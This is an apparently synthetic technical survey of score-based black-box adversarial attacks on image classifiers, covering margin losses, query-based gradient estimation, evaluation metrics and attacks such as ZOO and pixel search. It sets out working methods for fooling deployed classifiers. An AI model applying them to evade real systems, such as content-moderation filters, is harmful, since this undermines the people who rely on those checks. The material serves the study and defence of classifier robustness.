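# Score-based black-box attacks on image classifiers

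## What a score-based attack sees and how it is judged

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each category it has learned, such as a high score for "dog" and a lower one for "wolf". In the early 2010s, researchers found that very small, well-chosen changes to a picture can change the classifier's answer. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The direct way to make one is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model and computes exactly how each pixel value affects the scores. In a score-based attack, the attacker doesn't have the model, so they send it images and use changes in the returned scores to infer which alterations help. Sending one image and receiving its scores counts as one query. Online classifiers often charge per query or limit the query rate, so much of the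 research since 2017 has tried to reduce the number of queries needed.

### The perturbation and its bound

The original image x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. Inception v3, a Google network that researchers in this field often attack, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour channels, so d = 268,203. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition, in which an image x′ is an adversarial example for x, whose true class is y, if the classifier gives x′ its highest score for a class other than y, the distance between x′ and x is at most ε, and every value of x′ lies between 0 and 1. The last condition only ensures that x′ is a valid image.

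Most work measures the distance with either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The images within ε of x form a "ball", which for ℓ∞ is a box. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Andriushchenko and colleagues set ε = 0.05 for ℓ∞ and ε = 5 for ℓ2. The ℓ∞ limit lets every value change by about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 limit allows only about 2.5 steps per value if the attacker spreads the change evenly over an Inception v3 input (5/√268,203 ≈ 0.0097). But it also lets the attacker turn eight pixels from black to white, which uses almost the whole allowance. Neither ball contains the other (a change of ±0.05 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of nearly 26), so a query count under one norm is a poor guide to the count under the other.

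The bound is meant to keep the image's true class unchanged, on the assumption that a change with a small norm would not alter the label a person gives the image. But many changes that would not alter that label, such as a shift in colour, have a large norm. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng et al., 2026) drops the final pixel-space bound, and so has to measure image quality separately.

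An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific label chosen beforehand. The targeted attack is strictly harder, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not vice versa. Definitions of "wrong" differ slightly. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) compares the new label with the one the classifier gave the clean image, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues compare it with the true label. The two definitions agree on images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, and researchers normally attack only those.

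### The margin loss

The network's last layer outputs one unbounded number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which are positive and sum to one. "Scores" can mean either the logits or the probabilities.

To search for an adversarial example the attacker needs a single number that measures how close the current image is to success. The margin loss supplies it:

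L(x′, y) = s_y(x′) − max_{k ≠ y} s_k(x′)

Here s_k is the score of class k. The loss is positive while the true class leads, and the untargeted attack succeeds when it falls below zero. Take an invented classifier with three classes, a picture of a cat, and a slightly altered copy of that picture:

| | cat (true) | dog | fox | margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, logits | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
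| Original, probabilities | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.45 |
| Altered, logits | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Altered, probabilities | 0.406 | 0.549 | 0.045 | −0.14 |

The altered image is an untargeted success. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the sign of the loss is the same whether the attacker reads logits or probabilities, but its size differs. If the logits were 20, 5 and 0, the probability margin would be 1 to five decimal places, and a small improvement in the image would barely change it. Taking logarithms of the probabilities fixes this, because the shared denominator cancels and the difference of two log-probabilities equals the difference of the two logits (in the first row of the table, log 0.705 − log 0.260 = 1.0). This works only if the interface returns enough decimal places. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and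 colleagues, 2019) reports that ZOO, the 2017 attack that estimated the gradient one coordinate at a time, used log-probabilities in its loss.

For a targeted attack on class t, the loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t. If the attacker wanted "fox", this loss would start at 3.0 in logits and still be 2.5 after the alteration that changed the classifier's answer to "dog". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) attributes this form to a white-box attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who also cut the loss off at zero so that the search stops trying to raise the target class's score relative to the others once it leads.

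The main alternative to the margin loss is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, which the attacker tries to raise. It depends only on the probability of the true class, so it can rank two candidates in the wrong order. For example, if the first entry is the true class, the cross-entropy is 0.80 for a candidate with probabilities (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) and 0.92 for one with (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). It ranks the second candidate higher, although only the first is misclassified. The margin loss ranks them correctly.

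*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss as the largest probability minus the second largest. This equals the margin loss until the label flips, but it never goes below zero, so the attacker has to check the label as well.

### The step a white-box attacker would take

Given this loss, the attack is a constrained optimisation problem: minimise L(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε and all pixel values between 0 and 1, where p is ∞ or 2. The loss surface of a neural network is not convex, so a search is not guaranteed to find the minimum, but the attacker only needs a point where the loss is below zero.

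A white-box attacker usually solves this by projected gradient descent (PGD), which Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, describe as the backbone of some of the strongest white-box attacks. It starts at the original image and repeats one update, which for the two norms reads:

ℓ∞: xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − η · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

ℓ2: xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − η · ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₂)

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises with each input value, η is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed set back into it. Ilyas and colleagues maximise a classification loss, so their formula has a plus sign. For ℓ∞, the projection clips each value to between x − ε and x + ε, and then to between 0 and 1. With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, a value that starts at 0.50 and is pushed down at every step reaches 0.45 after five steps and stays there. For ℓ2, the projection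 scales the whole perturbation down to length ε if it is longer.

An ℓ∞ attack uses the sign of the gradient because, when no value may move by more than η, the largest first-order drop in the loss comes from moving every value by the full η against the sign of its slope. For a toy gradient of (0.20, −0.001, 0.05) and η = 0.01, this step moves all three values by 0.01 and lowers the loss by about 0.0025. An ℓ2 step of length 0.01 moves each value in proportion to its slope, so the first moves by 0.0097, the third by 0.0024 and the second hardly at all. An ℓ∞ attacker can therefore use the sign of each slope and ignore its size.

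Many score-based attacks keep this loop but replace ∇L with an estimate from queries. Others drop the gradient. Fu and colleagues describe these attacks as a generator that proposes a new image inside the ball and a rule that keeps the proposal only if the margin loss falls. One proposal may take several queries, so the number of iterations can differ from the number of queries, and only queries count against the budget.

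### What comes back from a query

How much of the score list an attacker can read depends on the service. In the full black-box setting of *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), the attacker sees the probability of every class. The "partial-information" setting gives only the scores of the top k classes, where k may be one, and the "label-only" setting gives an ordered list of labels without scores. The paper's example of partial information was the Google Cloud Vision service, which returned a list of varying length with confidence values that did not sum to one. The paper also described a Clarifai service for detecting indecent images that charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so an attack needing a million queries would cost about $2,400.

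*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) defines a score-based attacker as one who has all or some elements of the probability vector. Attacks that use only the label are called decision-based. Partial scores are often enough for an untargeted attack. With the top two scores, the attacker can compute the margin loss exactly as long as the true class leads, and once it no longer leads, the attack has succeeded. With only the top score, the attacker can't see the runner-up but can still try to lower the visible score. Partial scores hinder a targeted attack far more, because the target class will usually be missing from the list at the start, leaving the attacker no target score to increase. Ilyas and colleagues got round this by starting from an image of the target class and moving it step by step towards the original image.

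Most published attacks assume the attacker sees the complete score vector. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) systematically surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found only one designed for top-k scores, though they consider top-k access the most likely setting for a deployed service. They then adapted Square Attack, a random-search method, to targeted attacks that read only the top score, with a limit of 100,000 queries. It clearly beat the existing top-k attack but mostly lost to SignFlip, which reads only the label. An attacker who sees more can ignore the extra information and should never do worse, so this result reflects how little work has been done on the top-k setting.

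A service may also distort its scores on purpose. Fu and colleagues and Javeri and colleagues both propose defences that alter the returned scores without changing the top label, so the attacker optimises a loss that differs from the real one.

Some attackers have a surrogate model as well as query access to the target. The surrogate is a classifier the attacker owns, often trained on similar data, whose exact gradients can stand in for the target's. The attacker can make an adversarial example on the surrogate and simply submit it to the target, which is a transfer attack, or use the surrogate to guide queries, which Suya and colleagues call a hybrid attack.

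Target models may resist attacks in different ways. A robust model is one trained on adversarial examples so that small perturbations change its answer less often, which typically somewhat lowers its accuracy on clean images. Some models instead have gradient masking, whether by design or by accident, which means their gradients don't help an attacker find adversarial examples even though such examples exist nearby. Gradient masking can make a fragile model look robust, and it affects both white-box attacks and attacks that estimate the gradient from nearby queries.

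### Counting successes and queries

Researchers fix a query budget per image, often 10,000 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, and run the attack until it succeeds or the budget runs out. The success rate is the share of attacked images on which it succeeds, and the failure rate is the rest. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, so images it misclassified before the attack also lower it. If a model labels 780 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 741 of those, the success rate is 95% and the robust accuracy is 3.9%.

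Papers also report the mean and median number of queries. These figures need careful reading because they usually cover only successful attacks. A failed attack has no query count, since all we know is that the budget was too small. The practice of averaging over successes predates query counting. When an attack failed on some images, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) averaged the perturbation size over the successes alone.

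The problem is that each attack's sample then depends on which images it solves. Suppose two attacks are run on the same ten images with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A solves six easy images in 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 queries and fails on the four hard ones. Attack B solves each of the same six in half as many queries, solves three of the hard ones in 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000, and fails on the last.

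| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 90% |
| Mean queries over its own successes | 350 | 1,783 |
| Median queries over its own successes | 350 | 250 |
| Mean over the six images both solve | 350 | 175 |
| Mean over all ten, failures counted as 10,000 | 4,210 | 2,605 |

B does better than A on every image where the two differ, but the usual mean makes it look five times slower. Its mean is so high only because it also succeeded on images where A failed. The mean depends on the budget for the same reason. Cutting the budget to 1,000 lowers B's mean from 1,783 to 175 with no change to the attack, so means from experiments with different budgets cannot be compared.

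This happens with real attacks too. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared their Square Attack with SimBA-DCT, which tests one fixed direction at a time, on Inception v3 under the ℓ2 bound. SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries and failed on 35.5% of the images, while Square Attack averaged 1,100 and failed on 7.1%. On the images that all the compared attacks solved, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352. The ℓ∞ results in *Prior Convictions* show a milder case. An attack based on natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimates the gradient from random probes, averaged 1,735 queries with 22.2% failures. One of the bandit attacks the paper introduces averaged 1,781 with 11.6% failures, but only 1,214 on the images that NES had solved.

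The common remedy is to count queries only on images where every attack succeeded, but then the weakest attack determines which images remain. In the SimBA-DCT case, this removed at least 35.5% of the images, presumably the hardest ones. The median is less sensitive to a few successes that took many queries, but it is still computed over a different set of images for each attack. A curve of success rate against number of queries avoids the problem because the denominator always includes every image. It also shows which attack is ahead at 200 queries and which at 10,000.

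None of these measures includes the attacker's own computation. Suya and colleagues argue for counting local running time as well. This matters most for attacks that use a surrogate model, where a low query count can depend on a lot of offline computation, sometimes including training the surrogate.

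## How a gradient is estimated from function values

Estimating a gradient from function values is an old problem in optimisation. It arises, for example, when a simulator returns one number for each setting of its controls and there is no formula to differentiate. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the work of the optimisation theorist Yurii Nesterov, lists a 1952 finite-difference procedure by Kiefer and Wolfowitz among the early methods. The first score-based attacks used this field's formulas and faced the same main difficulty, which is that the number of function evaluations needed grows with the number of inputs.

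### Moving one value at a time

Let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so that x + μeᵢ is the image with one colour value raised by the probe size μ. The one-sided difference estimates the slope of the loss for that value as

[L(x + μeᵢ) − L(x)] / μ

and the two-sided difference estimates it as

[L(x + μeᵢ) − L(x − μeᵢ)] / 2μ

The errors of the one-sided and two-sided formulas follow from the Taylor expansion L(x ± μeᵢ) ≈ L(x) ± μL′ + μ²L″/2 ± μ³L‴/6, where L′, L″ and L‴ are the first three derivatives of the loss with respect to the i-th input value. The one-sided formula gives L′ + μL″/2, so its error is proportional to μ and to the curvature L″. In the two-sided formula the L″ terms cancel, leaving an error of μ²L‴/6. Cutting μ to a tenth therefore cuts the one-sided error to a tenth and the two-sided error to a hundredth.

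Estimating a full gradient takes d + 1 queries with one-sided differences, because every difference uses the same L(x), and 2d queries with two-sided differences. For one step of an attack on Inception v3, Ilyas and colleagues count 268,204 queries with the one-sided method, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) count 536,406 with the two-sided method in *ZOO*.

### Choosing the probe size

By these formulas, μ should be as small as possible, but a classifier returns scores with limited precision. The table shows estimates of the slope of eᵗ at t = 0.3 when the function values are given to three decimal places. The true slope is 1.350.

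| μ | One-sided estimate | Two-sided estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.752 | 1.407 |
| 0.1 | 1.420 | 1.355 |
| 0.01 | 1.300 | 1.350 |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |

The error comes from curvature at the top of the table and from rounding at the bottom. With μ = 0.0001, every value rounds to 1.350, so the estimated slope is zero.

Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) quantify this trade-off in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*. They assume that each returned loss is wrong by at most r, that the gradient changes by at most A per unit of distance, and that the second derivatives change by at most B per unit. The error in the estimated derivative for one input value is then at most Aμ/2 + 2r/μ for the one-sided difference and Bμ²/6 + r/μ for the two-sided one. The two terms in each bound are equal at μ = 2√(r/A) for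 the one-sided difference and μ = ∛(6r/B) for the two-sided one. With A = B = 1 and r = 10⁻⁶, this gives μ = 0.002 and an error of up to 0.002 for the one-sided difference, and μ ≈ 0.018 and an error of up to about 0.0001 for the two-sided one. In practice, the attacker knows neither A nor B and has to tune μ by trial. Noise that a service deliberately adds to its scores raises r, as coarser rounding does.

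The ZOO attack used two-sided differences with μ = 0.0001. Suppose the gradient for an Inception v3 input has length 1 and all its slopes are equal in size, at 1/√268,203 ≈ 0.0019. The two losses measured for one input value then differ by about 4 × 10⁻⁷, which six decimal places can't reliably show. Chen and colleagues conceded that numerical accuracy was a concern, but argued that an attack seldom needs accurate slopes, since a white-box attack that uses only their signs already works. That argument is reasonable as long as rounding preserves the sign, which it doesn't when the difference rounds to zero.

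### Moving every value at once

James Spall proposed a way round the factor d in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (1992). The attacker, in present terms, draws a list Δ of d random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and moves every value of the image together. The estimate of slope i is

[L(x + μΔ) − L(x − μΔ)] / (2μΔᵢ)

The numerator is the same for every i, so two queries give an estimate of the whole gradient, whatever d is. For small μ, the numerator divided by 2μ is approximately the sum of the slopes gⱼ, each multiplied by its random sign Δⱼ. Dividing by Δᵢ leaves gᵢ plus the other slopes with random signs, which average to zero over random draws of Δ.

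The toy gradient (0.20, −0.001, 0.05) shows how this works out. Reversing every sign in Δ gives the same estimate, so four rows cover all the cases:

| Δ | Sum of signed slopes | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +) | 0.249 | (0.249, 0.249, 0.249) |
| (+, +, −) | 0.149 | (0.149, 0.149, −0.149) |
| (+, −, +) | 0.251 | (0.251, −0.251, 0.251) |
| (+, −, −) | 0.151 | (0.151, −0.151, −0.151) |
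| Average | | (0.200, −0.001, 0.050) |

The average is exact, but each row alone is a poor estimate, and the second slope is wrong by a factor of at least 149 in every row. The estimates get worse as the number of dimensions d grows, because the error in each slope is about as large as the length of the whole gradient, while a typical slope is √d times smaller. For Inception v3, the error is about 518 times a typical slope.

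In *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (1998), Spall claimed that changing all the variables at once at random is as useful to an optimiser as changing each one separately, as finite differences do. His example was a neural network with 412 weights that controlled a simulated wastewater plant. After the first few iterations, the two methods reached similar accuracy per iteration, although simultaneous perturbation used 2 evaluations each time and finite differences used 824. Berahas and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion, because steps along a single random direction have to be about d times shorter, where d is the number of variables. The method then needs about d times as many iterations, which offsets the evaluations saved on each one.

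The two disagree mostly because they assume different settings. Spall's theory describes the limit of very many measurements, where the steps shrink and errors in their direction average out. He adds that the method does best, relative to others, when the measurements are noisy. Berahas and colleagues assume measurement errors with a fixed bound and want an accurate gradient at each step. An attacker with 10,000 queries and 268,203 input values is far from Spall's limit and has too few queries for an accurate gradient at each step.

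### Gaussian smoothing

Many later attacks draw each component of the direction from a standard normal distribution instead. Dividing by a component would then be dangerous, because some components are very close to zero, and Spall's conditions exclude the normal distribution for this reason. The usual estimate multiplies by the direction u:

ĝ = u · [L(x + μu) − L(x)] / μ

Dividing by a random sign is the same as multiplying by it, since the sign is +1 or −1. Nesterov (2011) analysed this estimate in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, and Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) published the journal version under the same title. Their convergence rates rely mainly on convexity, which a neural network's loss lacks, but the identities below don't require it.

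The analysis turns on the smoothed loss, L_μ(x) = E[L(x + μu)], which is the average loss over a Gaussian cloud of images around x. To find its gradient, write the average as an integral over the images y = x + μu. The centre x now appears only in the Gaussian density, and differentiating that density with respect to x multiplies it by (y − x)/μ², which equals u/μ. So

∇L_μ(x) = E[L(x + μu) · u] / μ

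Subtracting L(x) inside the bracket does not change the mean, because u averages to zero, so the estimate above is unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed loss. The two-sided version, u · [L(x + μu) − L(x − μu)] / 2μ, has the same mean because u and −u are equally likely. Subtracting matters a lot in practice because, with L(x) = 1 and μ = 0.001, each unsubtracted estimate would contain a useless random vector 1,000 times as long as u.

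The estimate is generally biased for the gradient of the original loss. For example, f(t) = t³ has zero slope at t = 0, but smoothing turns it into t³ + 3μ²t, which has slope 3μ² there. Averaging more samples does not remove this error. If f is quadratic, smoothing only adds a constant, as Nesterov notes, so the original and smoothed functions have the same gradient. Curvature alone therefore does not bias the Gaussian estimate, although it does bias a one-sided difference along a single coordinate. In the Gaussian estimate, curvature adds noise to each one-sided sample, which the two-sided form cancels.

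For a smooth loss, ∇L_μ(x) is the average of the true gradients over the cloud. The images in the cloud lie about μ√d away from x, so ∇L_μ(x) differs from the true gradient at x by at most about Aμ√d, which is 0.52A for Inception v3 with μ = 0.001. Nesterov's general bound, μA(d + 3)^(3/2)/2, is about 70 million times μA for the same network, too loose to help in choosing μ. Smoothing also gives a usable gradient where the loss has kinks, as it does in networks built from piecewise-linear units.

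A Gaussian probe changes each colour value by roughly μ and moves the whole image by about μ√d. If the gradient has length 1, the loss changes by about μ, around 500 times more than when a single value is probed in the ZOO example, so rounding causes less error. Some papers, including *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019), use directions of length 1 instead. The same μ then moves the image only 1/√d as far, so a value of μ from one paper can be badly wrong in another's formula.

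### How close the estimate comes to the gradient

Attacks usually average the estimate over q directions, then normalise it or take its signs, so its length hardly matters. Cosine similarity to the true gradient g is therefore the useful measure of its accuracy. When the step size μ is very small, each probe gives the inner product u · g for its direction u, and the estimate is the average of (u · g)u over the q directions.

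If the attacker probes q random, mutually perpendicular unit directions in a d-dimensional input space, the estimate points along the projection of the gradient g onto the space they span. The squared cosine between the estimate and g is the share of g's squared length that lies in that space. A full set of d perpendicular directions would account for all of g's squared length, and because the orientation is random, each direction accounts for 1/d of it on average. The q probed directions therefore account for q/d on average, so the cosine is about √(q/d).

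Independent random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the same rule holds while q is much smaller than d. When all directions are equally likely, a theorem by Cheng and colleagues gives q/(d + q − 1) in place of q/d. The table gives the cosine for perpendicular directions, in the full Inception v3 input space and in a space of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. The last column gives the cosine with only the part of the gradient that lies in the smaller space.

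| Directions q | Queries (two-sided) | Cosine, d = 268,203 | Cosine, 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.014 | 0.13 |
| 768 | 1,536 | 0.054 | 0.50 |
| 3,072 | 6,144 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.14 | – |
| 67,051 | 134,102 | 0.50 | – |

Reaching a cosine of 0.5 with the true gradient in the full space takes about 67,000 perpendicular directions, or about 89,000 independent ones. Even an attacker who used a whole budget of 10,000 queries on one gradient would reach only 0.14. With one-sided differences, 100 queries cover 99 directions instead of 50, which raises the cosine from 0.014 to 0.019 but adds more curvature noise to each probe.

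Random directions have no advantage here over random pixels. Unit vectors along single pixel values are also perpendicular, and a random choice of q of them has the same expected squared cosine, q/d. A more sophisticated calculation with the same random probes doesn't help much either. Ilyas and colleagues treat the q measurements as q linear equations in d unknowns and take the shortest gradient that satisfies them. They prove that this nearly equals the averaged Gaussian estimate when q is much smaller than d. The measurements can also be crude. *QEBA* (2020), on attacks that see only the label, proves that the sign of each difference alone still gives an expected cosine of c√(q/d), where c is between 0.64 and 1, and about 0.8 in high dimensions.

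If the estimate has a cosine of 0.014 with the true gradient, an ℓ2 step along it lowers the loss, to first order, by 1.4% of what a white-box step of the same length would achieve. For ℓ∞ attacks, Ilyas and colleagues took a single step of size 0.05 with a random 20% of the gradient's signs set correctly and the rest set at random. The classifier mislabelled more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. About 60% of the signs were right, including those correct by chance. If all the gradient's components had the same magnitude, an estimate from 50 Gaussian directions would get about 50.5% of the signs right, and reaching 60% would take some 17,000 directions.

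An attack that uses a few dozen directions per estimate needs many steps. As long as the gradient changes little between steps, the random errors in the estimates partly cancel, and the steps together act roughly like one estimate made with all of their directions.

### Searching in fewer dimensions

The budget limits q, so the other way to raise √(q/d) is to lower d. ZOO did this by optimising a 32 × 32 × 3 noise image and enlarging it by interpolation to 299 × 299 × 3 before adding it to the picture. The classifier still receives a full-sized image, but the attacker probes only 3,072 directions.

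The gain is smaller than the last column of the table suggests, because part of the gradient lies outside the smaller space and probes inside that space cannot detect it. Let m be the dimension of the smaller space and s the cosine between the gradient and its projection onto that space. With q perpendicular directions, the cosine between the estimate and the whole gradient is s√(q/m). This is approximate for ZOO, because interpolation makes neighbouring directions overlap. If s were 0.5, 50 directions would give a cosine of 0.064, nearly five times the full-space figure. After 3,072 directions, the cosine would reach 0.5 and stay there.

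The smaller space beats the full one at equal q whenever s exceeds √(m/d), which is 0.107 here. This threshold is low, since the space only has to hold more than 1.15% of the gradient's squared length, the average share for a randomly oriented space of 3,072 dimensions. Whether the space of enlarged noise images exceeds it, and by how much, depends on the gradients of real classifiers and can't be determined by algebra alone. Even with a high cosine, the attack can succeed only if the ball around the original image contains an adversarial example that a change within the smaller space can reach. Chen and colleagues warn that a small space may contain none.

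## Coordinate-wise finite differences and smaller search spaces, 2017 to 2018

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, adapts a strong white-box attack to an attacker who sees only scores. Carlini and Wagner had published the white-box attack in 2016. Projected gradient descent searches inside a ball of fixed size ε, whereas their attack looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

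over all valid images x′. Here ‖x′ − x‖₂² is the squared ℓ2 length of the change, f is the margin loss cut off at zero, and c sets the balance between them. If c is too small, the cheapest solution is to leave the picture almost unchanged and fail. If it is too large, the attack succeeds with a bigger change than it needs. On small images, Chen and colleagues tried up to nine values of c per image by binary search.

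Carlini and Wagner computed f from the logits, which ZOO replaces with log-probabilities. Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential, and their hardest test image shows why. Inception v3 classified it as a "bagel" with 97.0% confidence, and the attack had to change the label to "grand piano", which started at 0.0006%. Doubling the piano's probability reduces the difference between the two probabilities from 0.969994 to 0.969988, but reduces the difference between their logarithms from 12.0 to 11.3. A service that rounded to four decimal places would still return zero for the piano until its true probability had grown about eightfold.

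### Updating 128 values at a time

In each iteration, ZOO picks 128 input values at random, estimates the slope for each with two queries, and updates only those values. An iteration therefore uses 256 queries, and ZOO never computes a full gradient.

One of the two update rules Chen and colleagues tried was Adam, an optimiser widely used to train neural networks. Adam keeps a running average of each value's slope and another of its squared slope, and moves the value by η times the first average divided by the square root of the second. On the first visit to a value, this ratio is 1 or −1, so the value moves by η regardless of the slope's size. This fits the argument that an attack can work with rough slopes.

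The other rule, Newton's method, also uses the curvature along each coordinate, which ZOO estimates as

[L(x + μeᵢ) − 2L(x) + L(x − μeᵢ)] / μ²

where L is now the whole objective. The only new measurement is L(x), which all 128 coordinates share. The rule divides the slope by the curvature when the curvature is positive and otherwise follows the slope alone. Adam usually gave smaller changes in less time. Rounding may be part of the reason. With μ = 0.0001 the formula divides by 10⁻⁸, so an error of 10⁻⁷ in each loss value can put the curvature off by as much as 40.

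Carlini and Wagner kept pixel values in range by writing each one as (1 + tanh w)/2 and optimising w. This function is nearly flat where a pixel is close to black or white, so a small change in w barely alters the image, and with limited precision the estimated slope vanishes. Chen and colleagues therefore dropped the substitution on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and clipped the values instead. They kept it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where few pixels are close to black or white.

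The table sets the 2017 results beside the white-box attack. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean ℓ2 length of the change.

| Attack | Carlini–Wagner (white-box) | ZOO with Adam | ZOO with Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100%, 1.48 | 100%, 1.50 | 100%, 1.52 |
| MNIST, targeted | 100%, 2.01 | 98.9%, 1.99 | 98.9%, 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100%, 0.18 | 100%, 0.20 | 100%, 0.24 |
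| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100%, 0.38 | 96.8%, 0.40 | 97.0%, 0.54 |
| Inception v3, untargeted | 100%, 0.37 | 88.9%, 1.20 | – |

On the small images, ZOO with Adam nearly matched an attack with access to the network's gradient. In targeted attacks on MNIST, it changed the images slightly less on average, perhaps only because the mean leaves out the 1.1% of attacks that failed. The usual black-box method at the time was a transfer attack from a substitute network. With the same Carlini–Wagner attack run on the substitute, this method succeeded in 26.7% of targeted attacks on MNIST and 5.3% on CIFAR-10.

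ZOO needed many queries to achieve this, but Chen and colleagues did not report how many for these experiments. They gave running times instead, such as 3.4 minutes for an untargeted attack on a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.2 minutes for the white-box attack.

### Three economies for large images

MNIST images have 784 input values and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, so ZOO could search the full input space for both. ZOO updates 128 values per iteration, so one pass over all the values of an Inception v3 image takes 2,096 iterations, or more than half a million queries. Chen and colleagues added three techniques to reduce the number of queries.

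The simplest way to shrink the search space is to optimise a 32 × 32 × 3 noise image and enlarge it by interpolation, as the previous section described. A pass over all the coordinates then takes 24 iterations. Later attacks used other maps from a small space to a large one, based on square tiles or low-frequency wave patterns.

A 32 × 32 × 3 space may contain no adversarial example, however, so ZOO can also enlarge the space during the attack, using a hierarchical schedule. The attack starts with 32 × 32 × 3 values. When the loss stops falling noticeably, it resizes the noise found so far to 64 × 64 × 3 and continues, then does the same at 128 × 128 × 3. The early iterations find a coarse perturbation with few queries, and the later ones add detail.

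Each pass is slow again in the larger spaces (384 iterations at 128 × 128 × 3), and ZOO partly offsets this with importance sampling. It divides the picture into 8 × 8 regions, finds the largest change so far in each region and colour channel, and picks values to update with probability proportional to that change. In the bagel picture, the changes were concentrated in certain areas and strongest in the red channel. Chen and colleagues did not use this sampling in the 32 × 32 × 3 space, which is small enough to search thoroughly.

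For the untargeted attacks on Inception v3, Chen and colleagues used only the enlarged noise image. They attacked 150 ImageNet pictures with a limit of 1,500 iterations each, which is 384,000 queries or about 20 minutes on their hardware. ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of the pictures, with changes about three times as large in ℓ2 norm as the white-box attack's. Both results reflect the restricted search space and early stopping as well as errors in the gradient estimate, and they expected more iterations to improve both. The changes still had an ℓ2 norm of only 1.2, well below the limit of 5 common in later work. ZOO uses many of its queries to shrink successful changes that already meet that limit.

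### From bagel to grand piano

The untargeted attack had failed on the bagel picture. Chen and colleagues made the task harder by choosing the grand piano as the target. They allowed 20,000 iterations, moving to the 64 × 64 × 3 space at iteration 2,000 and to 128 × 128 × 3 at iteration 10,000. They then repeated the run with one technique removed at a time. The query counts below are the iteration counts multiplied by 256.

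| Run | First success (iteration) | Queries to first success | Final ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 15,227 | 3.90 million | 3.43 |
| No importance sampling | 17,403 | 4.46 million | 3.63 |
| No reset of Adam | 15,227 | 3.90 million | 3.48 |
| No hierarchical schedule | none | more than 5.12 million | – |

Without the hierarchical schedule, the attack failed, which Chen and colleagues attributed to the size of the search space. It was still making slow progress. Its final objective was 62.4 with c fixed at 10, so the leading class was at most about 500 times as probable as the piano, down from about 160,000 times at the start. Importance sampling saved some 560,000 queries. Resetting Adam's running averages at the first success made the final change slightly smaller. Until then the averages record how to raise the piano's score, but afterwards the attack only needs to shrink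 the change, and the old averages interfere with that.

These results come from one image, so they show that the schedule can decide the outcome but not how often it does. The piano only narrowly became the top class, with a probability of just over 0.6%, because the objective does not reward a wider lead. At the Clarifai price quoted earlier, the queries up to that point would have cost more than $9,000. Ilyas and colleagues wrote in 2018 that targeted attacks of this kind on ImageNet needed on the order of millions of queries.

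### Changing a few pixels

A year before ZOO, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) attacked classifiers pixel by pixel without estimating a gradient for the whole image. Its search starts from a random 10% of the pixel locations. In each round it changes every candidate pixel in turn, records the probability of the true class, and keeps a change at the five pixels that lowered it most. The next round's candidates come from small squares around those five. The search runs for at most 150 rounds, so it changes at most 750 pixels. The size of each change is not limited, so a pixel can go from one end of the brightness range to the other.

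On CNN-S, a VGG network (a type of image classifier common at the time), the search raised the ImageNet error rate from 58.3% to 93.6% while changing about 0.4% of the pixels. It fooled the network on about 85% of the images the network had classified correctly. On a deeper, 19-layer network that share was about 48%, and a one-step white-box attack did clearly better. The search uses up to about 500 queries a round, or 75,000 for a full run. *GreedyPixel*, a 2025 attack, still changes one pixel at a time but uses a surrogate model to decide which pixels to try first.

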